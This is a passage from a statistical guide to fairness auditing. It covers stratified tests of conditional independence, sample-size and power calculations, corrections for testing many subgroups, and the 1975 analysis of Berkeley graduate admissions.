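With two-person strata, the CMH test turns into McNemar's test, which auditors also use for deliberately matched pairs. An informative pair has one man, one woman and one approval, so e = 1/2 and v = 1/4. If the man gets the approval in b pairs and the woman in c pairs, then Σ(x − e) = (b − c)/2 and Σv = (b + c)/4, which gives

CMH = (b − c)² / (b + c).

The formula uses only pairs in which the two people got different decisions. With 100 pairs and q = p = 0.5, there are about 25 such pairs, and the test rejects if they divide 18 to 7 or more unevenly. With q = p = 0.1, there are about three. Even if all three favour the man, the statistic is 9/3 = 3, which is below the 3.84 needed to reject. An audit of 200 people would then usually pass whatever the employer did in those pairs.

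The chi-squared approximation also needs enough informative strata. According to the University of Chicago notes, strata can be as small as two people if the overall sample is large. Breslow and Day's textbook gives a more precise rule, due to Mantel and Fleiss. The expected value of Σx must be at least five away from both the smallest and largest values Σx could take given the margins of each stratum. With J informative pairs, Σx lies between 0 and J and its expected value is J/2, so the rule requires at least 10 informative pairs. That takes about 80 people when q and p are 0.5, and about 620 when they are 0.1. With fewer pairs, an auditor can treat each as a coin toss and calculate the p-value exactly. The result can then be significant at the 5% level only if at least six informative pairs point the same way.

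### Adding up chi-squared statistics

An auditor who wants to detect disparities that cancel can square the differences before adding them. The summed chi-squared test calculates Pearson's statistic in each stratum and adds up the results, and the summed G test does the same with the G statistic. Write O for the observed count in a cell and E for its expected count, which is the group's total in that stratum times the decision's total, divided by n. Over all the cells of all the strata,

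X² = Σ (O − E)² / E and G = 2 Σ O ln(O / E).

With two groups and two decisions, both tests normally use one degree of freedom per stratum. For the firm with sales and engineering departments, Pearson's statistic is 8 in each department, or 16 in total. With two degrees of freedom, this gives a p-value of 0.0003, while the CMH test gives a p-value of 1.

Neither test can reject conditional independence when the strata are too small. In a two-by-two table, Pearson's statistic equals the number of cases times the squared correlation between group and decision, so it can't exceed the number of cases. Summed over all strata, it can't exceed the total number of cases. The threshold for rejection depends on the number of strata and is always higher than that number. With 200 cases in 200 strata, the statistic can be at most 200, but the 5% threshold is 234, so the test cannot reject. The G statistic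 can reach 1.39 times the number of cases, so with 200 cases it becomes unable to reject at about 240 strata.

In practice the statistics stay far below these maximums. Suppose 200 applicants, half of them women, fall at random into 200 equally common strata, and the employer approves every man and refuses every woman. Most applicants have nobody of the other sex in their stratum. Pearson's statistic then averages about 79 and the G statistic about 104, against a threshold of 234. On the same data the CMH statistic is around 45, against a threshold of 3.84.

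Correcting the test by counting degrees of freedom only for the informative strata can produce the opposite error. In an informative pair, all four expected counts are 1/2, and each observed count is either 0 or 1. Pearson's statistic for the pair is therefore 4 × (1/2)² / (1/2) = 2, whichever person got the approval, and J such pairs always total 2J. Seven pairs give 14, just under the threshold of 14.07 for seven degrees of freedom, but eight give 16, above the threshold of 15.51. With eight or more pairs, the test always rejects, even if the employer tossed a coin for every decision. The G statistic for each pair is 4 ln 2 = 2.77, so three pairs are enough to guarantee rejection.

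Kim and colleagues studied the usual version, in which every possible stratum counts. They considered departures from conditional independence of at least a fixed size, roughly a 25-point disparity in every stratum when the groups are equal and half the people get approval. They proved that if the number of strata grows faster than the number of cases, the power of both tests tends to zero against the least favourable of these departures, even as the auditor collects more data. This is because most cases may fall into a few common strata and leave the rest empty, while the threshold depends on the number of possible strata.

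### Shuffling within strata

An auditor who shuffles decisions within each stratum, as in the earlier card example, does not need a chi-squared threshold. If s of B shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (s + 1)/(B + 1). The added 1s count the real data as one of the shuffles. Empty strata have no effect on the p-value.

Shuffling within strata controls false positives but adds no information. In two-person strata, each informative pair contributes 2 to Pearson's statistic however it is shuffled, so every shuffled total equals the real one and the p-value is always 1. The CMH statistic varies between shuffles because it depends on whether the man or the woman in each pair was approved. With pairs, a test can therefore detect that men do better overall, but not that men do better in some strata and women in others.

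Kim and colleagues' UCI test (for U-statistic conditional independence) uses a statistic that estimates how far a stratum departs from independence. The stratum must contain at least four people. Under the null hypothesis, the statistic's average is exactly zero. For example, in a stratum of two men and two women with two approvals, there are six ways to assign the approvals. In two of them, both approvals go to the same sex, and the statistic is 2/3. In the other four, each sex gets one, and the statistic is −1/3, so the average over all six is zero. The test multiplies each stratum's statistic by the number of people in the stratum, adds up the results, and finds the p-value by shuffling.

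Detecting disparities in any direction takes a great deal of data. In a stratum of four people, the UCI statistic is always zero unless it contains exactly two men, two women, two approvals and two refusals. With q = p = 0.5, only 14% of four-person strata meet this condition, while 77% are informative for the CMH test. With q = p = 0.1, the shares are 0.2% and 12%.

A variant, wUCI, gives less weight to common categories of group and decision, so that they do not dominate the total. Kim and colleagues compared the two tests with the summed chi-squared and G tests in eight simulated scenarios. They set the thresholds for all four tests by shuffling, to keep the comparison fair. There were 10 strata, and the two variables under test had 20 categories each, far more than in most audits. No test was best in every scenario. The chi-squared and G tests did best when the variables were dependent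 in nine strata and independent in the tenth, which used only two categories of each variable. When the dependence was confined to a stratum of that kind, they had low power and the UCI test had high power. Because the UCI test weights strata by size, it also had more power when the dependence was in the large strata and less when it was in the small ones. The wUCI test was seldom far behind the best. Kim and colleagues also used samples from a data set of 53,940 diamonds to test whether price and clarity were independent for stones of the same colour or cut. There, wUCI had the most power, UCI slightly less, and the chi-squared test much less than the others.

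An auditor should therefore choose the statistic by what kind of unfairness is plausible. If a single policy or screening algorithm produced the decisions, any disparity probably runs in the same direction in most strata, and the CMH statistic makes better use of small strata. If many managers decided independently, their biases may cancel out, and a test such as UCI is worth using, provided that enough strata have four or more people.

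### How the required sample grows with the number of strata

Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how many cases are necessary to detect dependence of any pattern. Let K be the number of strata and ε the distance between the true distribution and the nearest one that satisfies conditional independence. (The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) A test must give the right answer at least two thirds of the time, both when the null is true and when the distance is at least ε. For two groups and two decisions, the number of cases it needs is proportional to

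max{ √K / ε², min( K^(7/8) / ε, K^(6/7) / ε^(8/7) ) }.

They proved that this is the smallest number of cases with which a test can succeed, up to a constant factor.

When there are few strata and the disparity is small, √K/ε² is the largest term in the formula. Quadrupling the number of strata then doubles the number of cases needed, and halving the disparity to be detected quadruples it. When there are many strata, one of the other two terms is the largest, and the number of cases needed grows almost in proportion to K, so doubling the strata multiplies it by about 1.8. For ε = 0.1, which is roughly a 20-point disparity in every stratum when the groups are equal in size and half the people are approved, the change comes at about 460 strata. Because the constant factor is unspecified, an auditor can use the formula to see how the requirement grows but not to calculate how many files to collect.

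The growth is steep because dependence of unknown direction can be detected only in strata with at least four cases. Canonne and colleagues measure the dependence in a stratum by the square of p₀₀p₁₁ − p₀₁p₁₀, where the p's are the probabilities of the four combinations of group and decision. Each term of the expanded square is a product of four probabilities, so an unbiased estimate needs four separate observations. If 1,000 cases fall at random into 10,000 equally common strata, about 50 pairs of cases will share a stratum, but there is only a 4% chance that at least one stratum contains four or more. An auditor who looks only for a disparity in a constant direction can use the pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of cases, so for a given disparity the required sample size rises only in proportion to √K.

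Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, later measured dependence by the average information that one variable gives about another within a stratum, but the problem remained. For two groups and two decisions, their upper bound on the necessary sample again grows with K^(7/8) or K^(6/7), ignoring logarithmic factors. They too attribute the difficulty to rare strata, which seldom yield repeated cases.

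### Software that assumes independence

Some software responds to sparse data by skipping the test and reporting independence. Causal-discovery programs run many conditional independence tests to draw a graph of which variables affect which, and they leave out the link between two variables if a test does not reject independence. One such program is the R package pcalg. According to Andri and Kalisch's *G square Test for (Conditional) Independence of Binary Variables*, its function for variables with two values requires at least 10 cases per degree of freedom by default. With fewer, the function does not calculate the G statistic, but assumes independence and issues a warning.

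Holding s two-valued variables fixed creates 2ˢ strata and as many degrees of freedom, each of which requires ten cases. Four such variables require 160 cases and five require 320, so an auditor with 200 cases can hold only four fixed. If the auditor adds a fifth, the function reports that sex and decision are independent, even if the employer approved every man and refused every woman. The package's page on RDocumentation gives the same rule for variables with more levels. With six departments, five grades and four bands of experience held fixed, an audit has 120 strata and needs 1,200 cases.

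The rule prevents the misleading G statistics described above, but having too few cases to test is not the same as finding independence. In a graph with dozens of variables, a warning in the program's log may be the only sign of the difference. An option in the package lowers the degrees of freedom by one for every empty cell, down to a minimum of one. This lowers the threshold for rejection and could cause false rejections in very sparse tables, as with the eight pairs.

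### Continuous covariates

Test scores, incomes and ages in days rarely repeat exactly. If an auditor treats every distinct value as a stratum, nearly every stratum contains one person and so gives the test no information. The common solution is to divide the variable into bins. Mantel and Haenszel advised broad bins for small studies, noting that 10-year age bands might leave enough people to compare while one-month bands would not.

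Broad bins have a drawback too, because people in the same bin can still have different scores. Suppose 200 applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the share of men among applicants with a given score equals that score, so men tend to score higher. The employer ignores sex and approves each applicant with a probability equal to their score, so the process is fair given the score. The table shows the average disparity within bins, weighted as in the CMH test, and the number of cases left after subtracting one for each occupied bin.

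| Number of bins | False disparity (percentage points) | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 199 |
| 2 | 11 | 198 |
| 5 | 2 | 195 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 190 |
| 100 | Under 0.01 | 113 |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01 | 19 |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01 | 2 |

By a normal approximation, the CMH test at the 5% level would wrongly reject nearly every time with one bin, about 35% of the time with two and about 6% with five. Ten bins work well here, but an auditor who conditions on three such scores, with ten bins each, has 1,000 strata and about 19 cases left. Ten bins work only because the approval rate rises smoothly with the score. If the employer used a pass mark that fell in the middle of a bin, a larger share of the men than of the women in that bin could be above it, which could create a large false disparity there.

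Data alone cannot rule out such abrupt changes, so the general problem is unsolvable. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that if the covariate is continuous, a test that keeps its type I error at or below 5% for every conditionally independent distribution has at most 5% power against every alternative. An auditor who ignored the data and rejected conditional independence at random in one audit in 20 would do as well. The result holds for any number of cases. It also holds when group and decision have only two values each, since the proof depends only on the continuous covariate. If the covariate has only two values, the auditor can avoid the problem by testing each stratum and combining the results.

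The proof shows that for any unfair process there is a fair one that the test cannot tell apart from it. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two variables that each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of a third variable plus independent noise. The two are conditionally independent because the third variable explains their entire relationship. But to anyone who does not look at that digit, they appear strongly dependent and the third variable appears irrelevant. A test that rejected the null for an unfair process that looked the same would also reject it here, where it is true.

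Many common tests offer a weaker guarantee. For each distribution that satisfies the null, the type I error rate eventually falls to the level as cases accumulate, with no limit on how many cases that takes. Sutherland (2026) showed in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that with a continuous covariate, no test can meet even this guarantee and also be certain, given enough data, to detect every departure from conditional independence. Sutherland also constructed a test that meets the guarantee and whose power eventually exceeds the level for every alternative, tending to 100% for all those with dependence above a threshold the analyst chooses. For discrete covariates, the paper proves that splitting the sample into strata controls the error at every sample size and eventually detects any dependence, though detection may take far more cases than an auditor has.

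To test with a continuous covariate, an auditor therefore has to assume something about the process. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists two common assumptions. One is that the distribution of a variable changes smoothly with the covariate, which makes binning reasonable. The other is that the analyst knows, or can estimate well, how one of the variables depends on the covariate. The paper explores a third, that one variable tends to rise with the covariate, as approval usually does with a test score.

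Shah and Peters proposed a test of the second kind, the generalised covariance measure. The auditor predicts the decision from the score with one regression and the group from the score with another. The test checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. It is valid in large samples if both regressions are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. Like the CMH test, it averages over the score, so a disparity that favours men at low scores and women at high ones can cancel out.

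Kernel tests can detect such a pattern by giving more weight to comparisons between people with similar scores. The analyst has to choose how similar, and He and colleagues found the same trade-off as with bins. A kernel that is too wide blurs opposite disparities together, and one that is too narrow leaves too few cases to compare. They also found that false rejections come mainly from errors in the regressions. If both regressions miss the same bend in the data, their errors are correlated even when the process is fair. In simulations with a multidimensional covariate, the test falsely rejected 21% of the time when the same dimensions drove both the predictions and the dependence under test, and 10% when different ones did.

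With 200 cases to fit the regressions, some kernel widths produced many false rejections, while with 1,000 cases the error rate stayed under control at every width. Choosing the width expected to give the most power led to more false rejections, because it favoured widths at which regression errors looked like real dependence. Adding cases to the test without improving the regressions also makes false rejection more likely, and eventually almost certain.

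Auditors have begun to use these methods in place of bins. In *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) test whether a ranking of people depends on a protected attribute once task-relevant features are held fixed. They use kernels to remove what the features explain and measure the association that remains. To get a p-value, they fit a model that predicts the protected attribute from the features, draw 1,000 artificial sets of attributes from it, and count how often the artificial association is at least as large as the real one. If the p-value is above the chosen significance level, the audit reports "no evidence of residual use". The error rate is exact if the auditor knows the true relationship between the attribute and the features. With a fitted model, the error rate depends on the quality of the fit, which a small sample also limits.

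## How many cases an audit needs to detect a disparity

Before testing any decisions, an auditor can use a short calculation to estimate how many are needed to detect a disparity of a given size. The number is usually larger than auditors expect, and it rises further when a fairness criterion uses only some of the cases, when one group is small, or when the audit covers many subgroups.

### The two-group formula

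Suppose an employer's true approval rates are 50% for men and 30% for women, and the auditor has n decisions on each group. If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates, the observed gap varies from sample to sample with a standard error of

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

A test at the 5% level rejects when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short of the cut-off half the time, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean 20% of the time. The true gap then equals 2.80 standard errors. Since 2.80² is about 7.85, solving for n gives

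n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For rates of 50% and 30%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04 = 90.3, so the auditor needs 91 men and 91 women. For 90% power, the auditor needs 121 of each. Fisher's test requires about a tenth more cases than the formula gives because it is conservative. An auditor who holds other variables fixed should add roughly one case per stratum, and more if the groups are unevenly spread over the strata.

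With only 20 men and 20 women, the standard error is 15 points and the power is 26%. The observed gap must be at least about 30 points to be significant, so an audit of this size that detects the true 20-point disparity overstates it by about half or more.

The formula requires a guess at both rates. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests taking them from the model's training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study. An auditor with none of these can still find an upper limit, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. The required number per group is therefore never much above 4 divided by the square of the disparity, or 100 for a disparity of 20 points and 1,600 for 5 points.

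### The minimum detectable disparity

Auditors of past decisions usually cannot choose n, so they instead need to calculate the minimum detectable disparity, which is the smallest true disparity that the test would detect with 80% power given the available cases. In the table, "rates around 50%" means that the two groups' rates are equally far from 50%, one above and one below.

| People per group | Power for 50% against 30% | Minimum detectable disparity, rates around 50% | Minimum detectable disparity, rates around 10% |
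|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 41 points | None |
| 50 | 55% | 27 points | 16 points |
| 100 | 84% | 19 points | 12 points |
| 500 | Over 99% | 9 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10,000 | Over 99% | 2 points | 1 point |

The minimum detectable disparity shrinks with the square root of n, so ten times as many cases make it only about three times smaller. The 12-point gap in the last column is large for rates around 10%, since it means that the employer approves 4% of one group and 16% of the other. With 20 people per group and rates around 10%, no disparity is detectable with 80% power, because even the widest possible gap, 0% against 20%, gives only about 60% power.

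### Criteria that use only part of the sample

Demographic parity uses every decision, but most other criteria use only some of them. To account for this, Singh and colleagues replace p(1 − p) in the formula with a variance for each criterion. Here b is the share of the group with the positive outcome, and s is the share that the algorithm approves or flags.

| Rate that the auditor compares | Variance in each group |
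|---|---|
| Share approved (demographic parity) | s(1 − s) |
| True positive rate (equal opportunity) | TPR(1 − TPR) / b |
| False positive rate | FPR(1 − FPR) / (1 − b) |
| Positive predictive value | PPV(1 − PPV) / s |
| Negative predictive value | NPV(1 − NPV) / (1 − s) |

(The published table prints the true positive and true negative rates in the last two rows, where the predictive values belong.)

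Suppose a screening model finds 80% of the sick patients in one group and 75% in another. To detect this 5-point disparity, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 sick patients per group. If 10% of patients have the disease, that means about 10,900 patients per group. Detecting a 5-point disparity in false positive rates, say 20% against 25%, takes about 1,090 healthy patients per group. Since 90% of patients are healthy, about 1,210 patients per group would be enough. An audit of equalized odds can therefore have ample power to detect a disparity in one error rate and very little for the other.

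Singh and colleagues examined a model that predicts whether someone in the American Community Survey earns more than $50,000, comparing white and Black respondents. Detecting the 9-point gap in the share predicted to earn more than $50,000 requires 855 people in total. The gap in true positive rates is larger, at 11 points, but detecting it requires 1,379 people. A 3-point gap in true negative rates requires 6,540, and a 0.3-point gap in negative predictive value requires 846,671. Singh and colleagues calculated all these totals assuming that the auditor can choose how many people to sample from each group.

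Education researchers often compare groups using a measure called ABROCA. For each group, they plot the model's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible cut-off for the model's score. ABROCA is the area between the two groups' curves. The area under a single curve, or AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

ABROCA cannot be negative, so chance alone makes it positive in nearly every sample. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025), Borchers found that ABROCA followed none of the standard distributions tried, and proposed a test that shuffles the group labels. In simulations with equal groups and balanced outcomes, 1,000 test cases gave 80% power only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1, for example 0.8 against 0.7. For a difference of 0.05, power was still well below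 80% with 2,000 cases.

Borchers then held the difference at 0.1 and split the groups, the outcomes, or both 90/10. Power stayed low at 2,000 cases, and it was lowest when both were unbalanced. The smaller group then has about 200 cases, and only about 20 of them have the rarer outcome. Researchers usually keep about a fifth of their data for testing, and in higher education this test set rarely exceeds 2,000 students. Many published findings that a student model is fair may therefore come from tests that could detect only large differences.

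### Groups of unequal size

When the groups differ in size, each has its own term in the standard error:

√{p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂}.

The smaller group's term dominates. The table shows the power for 200 applicants when the employer approves 50% of men and 30% of women.

| Men | Women | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 84% |
| 160 | 40 | 68% |
| 180 | 20 | 45% |
| 190 | 10 | 27% |

As with the Mantel–Haenszel measure of information, adding more men soon stops raising the power by much. With 20 women, the power stays at or below about 50% however many men the auditor adds. Reaching 80% takes at least 42 women, even with records on a million men. The first thing to check is therefore the size of the smallest group, or of the part of it that the criterion uses.

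Power can fall sharply as the smaller group shrinks. In *FairTree*'s simulations with 500 cases in total, one of the paper's tests detected a fixed difference in average prediction error 99.9% of the time when the groups were the same size, 91% of the time when the smaller group had 100 people, and 32% of the time when it had 50.

### What the test measures

The sample-size formula applies to a comparison of two rates. When an algorithm produces scores instead of decisions, the required sample size also depends on which feature of its errors the auditor compares. *FairTree* simulates a model that grades essays from 1 to 4 and gives one group grades that are too low. It applies two tests to five attributes, only one of which matters, and corrects both tests for the number of attributes. Each row below gives the power of the two tests on samples of the same size.

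| Essays | Difference in average error (marks) | Permutation test | Fluctuation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 17.6% | 74.6% |
| 200 | 0.3 | 15.0% | 89.4% |
| 500 | 0.2 | 9.0% | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 7.8% | 97.5% |

Both tests kept false positives at or near 5%. They use different statistics, so the results don't show that shuffling itself is a weak method. The permutation test compares the average squared error, which is the same whether marks are too high or too low by a given amount. The fluctuation test adds up the signed errors and checks whether the running total drifts. If a model marks one group 0.2 too low, the average signed error changes by 0.2, but the average squared error changes by only about 0.04. Detecting the change in squared error takes more than ten times as many essays. A permutation test on signed errors would not have this disadvantage.

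The advantage also depends on the kind of unfairness. When the model's marks were only more erratic for one group, the permutation version identified the problem in 93% of samples and the fluctuation version in 83%. An auditor who suspects that a model marks one group down should compare signed errors, and one who suspects unreliable marks should compare their spread.

### The smallest group that a test can resolve

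Below a certain size, a group's result cannot be significant, whatever decisions its members receive. Ferrara and colleagues call this the resolution limit. They use a Wald test when the group and everyone else each have at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals, and a Bayesian test otherwise. The Bayesian test starts from a flat prior, which treats all refusal rates for the group as equally likely, and updates it with the data. It rejects parity if the 95% credible interval, which contains the middle 95% of the updated probability, excludes a disparity of zero.

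This explains the earlier figure of 35 people for a system that refuses 90% of everyone. If the system refuses all n members of a group, the lower end of the credible interval for the group's refusal rate is 0.025^(1/(n + 1)). With 34 members this is just under 90%, so the group's rate could still be the same as everyone else's. With 35 it is 90.3%, and the test rejects. By the same formula, a group needs 5 members if the system refuses half of everyone, 16 if it refuses 80%, and 71 if it refuses 95%. These are the smallest groups for which the test can reject, and good power against realistic disparities requires far more people.

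The reason for switching tests is that Wald intervals fail near 0% and 100%, as the earlier comparison of tests on six applicants also showed. In census data on incomes, one subgroup had only two members, and the model gave neither a favourable prediction. The Wald interval put the subgroup's disparity between −20.4 and −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two people. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data many times, gave the same interval. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points, so the test did not reject the hypothesis of fairness.

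The Bayesian test also has a weakness, because a flat prior does not guarantee a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose again that a system refuses 90% of people, and that it approves the only member of some subgroup. By the calculation above, the test flags the system as favouring this subgroup, but a fair system would produce this result for one in ten single-member subgroups.

Ferrara and colleagues also compared their test with a fixed threshold of 10 points on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small subgroup, the threshold indicated unfairness in about half the splits, while the test gave the same result in all of them. They consider this consistency an advantage, and the test does avoid false alarms. But a test with almost no power would be just as consistent, because it would almost never reject.

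### Testing many subgroups

An auditor who tests 20 subgroups of a fair system at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false rejection, if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each uses a level of 0.25%, and the cut-off rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.02. The table shows the effect for rates of 50% and 30%.

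| Number of tests | Level for each test | Power with 91 per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 91 |
| 5 | 1% | 59% | 135 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 50% | 154 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 42% | 172 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 25% | 215 |

Even for 100 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires only about 2.4 times as many people per comparison. Dividing the sample into subgroups usually raises the minimum detectable disparity by more than the correction does. With rates around 50%, a comparison of 1,000 people with 1,000 others can detect a disparity of 6 points. If the auditor divides the same 2,000 people into 20 subgroups of 100 and compares each with everyone else, the minimum rises to 14 points before correction and to 20 points after it.

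Two other corrections reject more often than Bonferroni. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with the level divided by the number of tests, m, the next with the level divided by m − 1, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it limits the chance of making any false rejection. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among the rejections. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k/m times the level, and flags the k subgroups with the smallest p-values, as *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes for subgroup audits.

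Suppose five subgroups have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30. Bonferroni flags one subgroup, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared the methods in audits of language models, using data with disparities planted in known subgroups. Holm flagged almost the same subgroups as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted disparities, but a much smaller share of its flags were correct. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore better for a first screening that the auditor will follow up with new data than for a final accusation.

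Some auditors want a single score for all subgroups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of each disparity that sampling noise cannot explain. A subgroup whose interval runs from 5 to 35 points scores 5, one whose interval contains zero scores zero, and the overall score is the average. This prevents noise in tiny subgroups from looking like bias. But tiny subgroups nearly always score zero because their intervals are wide, so an auditor can lower the overall score by dividing people into smaller subgroups, even if the decisions stay the same.

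### Large gaps in small cells

When subgroups differ greatly in size, the evidence may be weakest for those with the largest gaps. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, studied this using simulated patients with built-in disparities. They audited models for 16 diseases on 15 attributes, such as race, income and housing, and on three combinations of attributes. This produced 78 subgroups with a median size of 308 patients. Fifty-four had fewer than 500, and the smallest had 30.

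For each attribute, Roy and colleagues used a permutation test on the largest gap in true or false positive rates between any two subgroups. They also calculated a minimum detectable disparity from the number of patients with the disease in the smallest subgroup, assuming a rate of 30%.

| Attribute | Largest gap | Sick patients in smallest subgroup | Minimum detectable disparity | Diseases with a significant gap |
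|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 51 points | 39 | 29 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

Race had a larger gap than food security but was significant for fewer diseases. Across the 15 attributes, the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the number of significant results was 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when Roy and colleagues divided each gap by its minimum detectable disparity. Part of this increase is expected, because test statistics predict significance and the ratio is close to a test statistic. The minimum detectable disparity is 2.80 standard errors. The result for age is more useful to an auditor. The 11-point age gap was never significant, but the audit could not have reliably detected an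 age gap below 33 points.

The formula overestimated the minimum detectable disparity for some attributes. Disparities by race were statistically significant for 11 diseases, although the gap for race was less than half the formula's minimum. One likely reason is that the formula uses the size of the smallest subgroup, while the largest gap may be between two larger subgroups. Another is that the tests pooled three simulated cohorts, while the patient counts seem to describe only one.

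The largest gap, 70 points, was for combinations of race and insurance, where the smallest subgroup had about three sick patients. The minimum detectable disparity was 102 points, more than the largest possible gap of 100, and Roy and colleagues did not test this gap. Chance alone often produces gaps of this size. If a model finds half the sick patients in every subgroup, two subgroups with three sick patients each will differ by 67 points or more 22% of the time, and an audit of 14 subgroups compares 91 pairs.

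In *KAISEN*, Roy and colleagues state that detecting a 5-point disparity with 80% power takes about 8,000 patients per group, but this figure needs correcting before anyone uses it for planning. The table containing it also gives a minimum detectable disparity of 1.6 points for groups of that size. The two columns agree if the simulated disparity was about 1.5 points and the underlying rate about 16%. At that rate, the sample-size formula requires only about 850 patients per group to detect a 5-point disparity.

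### Fixing the sample size in advance

A few auditors now do these calculations first and use the results to limit what they test. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, audited their own company's software, which helps US health insurers decide whether to approve a treatment in advance. They calculated each comparison's power to detect a 5-point disparity in error rates, and treated any result with less than 80% power as inconclusive. If the error rates were 10% and 15%, reaching 80% power would take about 680 cases per group. The audit had 7,166 cases, but could compare racial groups only where the clinical records stated the patient's race. The observed racial disparity was small, but they reported the evidence on race as inconclusive.

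*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models, applies the same reasoning to matched pairs. One test checks whether a model refuses requests involving one group more often than those involving another. As in McNemar's test, only pairs with different outcomes count. With nine such pairs, the test reaches 80% power only if they go against the same group at least 91% of the time. Detecting a three-to-one imbalance takes about 30 such pairs. The protocol therefore raised the total number of pairs in this test from 30 to 50, but 50 pairs include 30 that count only if the model refuses just one of the two requests in 60% of them. The protocol tests hypotheses only on data pooled across all subject areas. For single areas, which have 30 to 40 pairs each, it reports an interval without a test, and the software labels anything below 25 pairs "insufficient sample".

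## One data set, opposite verdicts: Berkeley admissions

Even an audit with thousands of cases can give opposite verdicts depending on the test. A well-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, the university admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) examined whether the decisions depended on sex. All three worked at Berkeley, where Hammel was an associate dean of the graduate division.

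If men and women had been admitted at the same rate, the university would have admitted about 277 more women. Pearson's chi-squared statistic for the pooled table, with the Yates correction, is 110.8, so chance is not a credible explanation for the difference.

Since each department's faculty mainly decided whom to admit, Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible. Of the 101 departments, 16 had no women applicants or rejected nobody, which left 85 to test. At the 5% level, four departments had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men. No group of departments accounted for the overall shortfall of 277 women.

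### Simpson's paradox

The explanation is Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a pooled table disappears or changes direction once the table is divided by a third variable. This could happen at Berkeley only because men and women applied to different departments and those departments admitted different shares of their applicants. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and they tended to choose departments that were hard to enter. Weighted by department size, the correlation between a department's admission rate and the share of men among its applicants was 0.56, and it was 0.65 in the 17 largest departments.

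Bickel and colleagues illustrate this with two invented departments. One admits half the applicants of each sex, and the other admits a third. Together they admit 45% of men and 38% of women, so the rates are equal within strata but not overall, as with the college algorithm described earlier.

The pooled test therefore gave the right answer about demographic parity, which Berkeley's admissions violated, but it did not test conditional parity given department.

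### Combining 85 departments

Bickel and colleagues combined the departmental results in several ways. One was Fisher's method for combining p-values, which is unrelated to Fisher's exact test. It adds up −2 ln p over the departments and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per department.

| Method | Null hypothesis | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Summed chi-squared | Independence in every department | 0.0006 |
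| Fisher's method, two-sided | Independence in every department | 0.029 |
| Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel (CMH) | Independence in every department | 0.003 |
| Fisher's method, one-sided | No bias, or bias in favour of women | 0.85 |

The CMH test also shows the direction of the difference. Given the departments women applied to, Bickel and colleagues expected 1,433 of them to get in, and the university admitted 1,493, or 60 more. They concluded that there was "a small but statistically significant bias in favor of women". All three tests of conditional independence given department rejected it at the 5% level, although Bhadane and colleagues describe the 1975 analysis as having found too little evidence to reject it.

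The CMH test found no significant difference in any of the four years before 1973. Fisher's method gave p-values of 0.99 for 1969, 1970 and 1971, which are suspiciously high, though they could be mistaken for strong support for fairness. If the p-values were uniformly distributed, as they should be under a true null, the probability of three years in a row at 0.99 or above would be one in a million. A likely cause is small departments, where a Yates-corrected p-value is usually too high, and combining dozens of them compounds the error. Bickel and colleagues warn that when very few women apply to a department, the evidence on whether it is biased is "really worthless".

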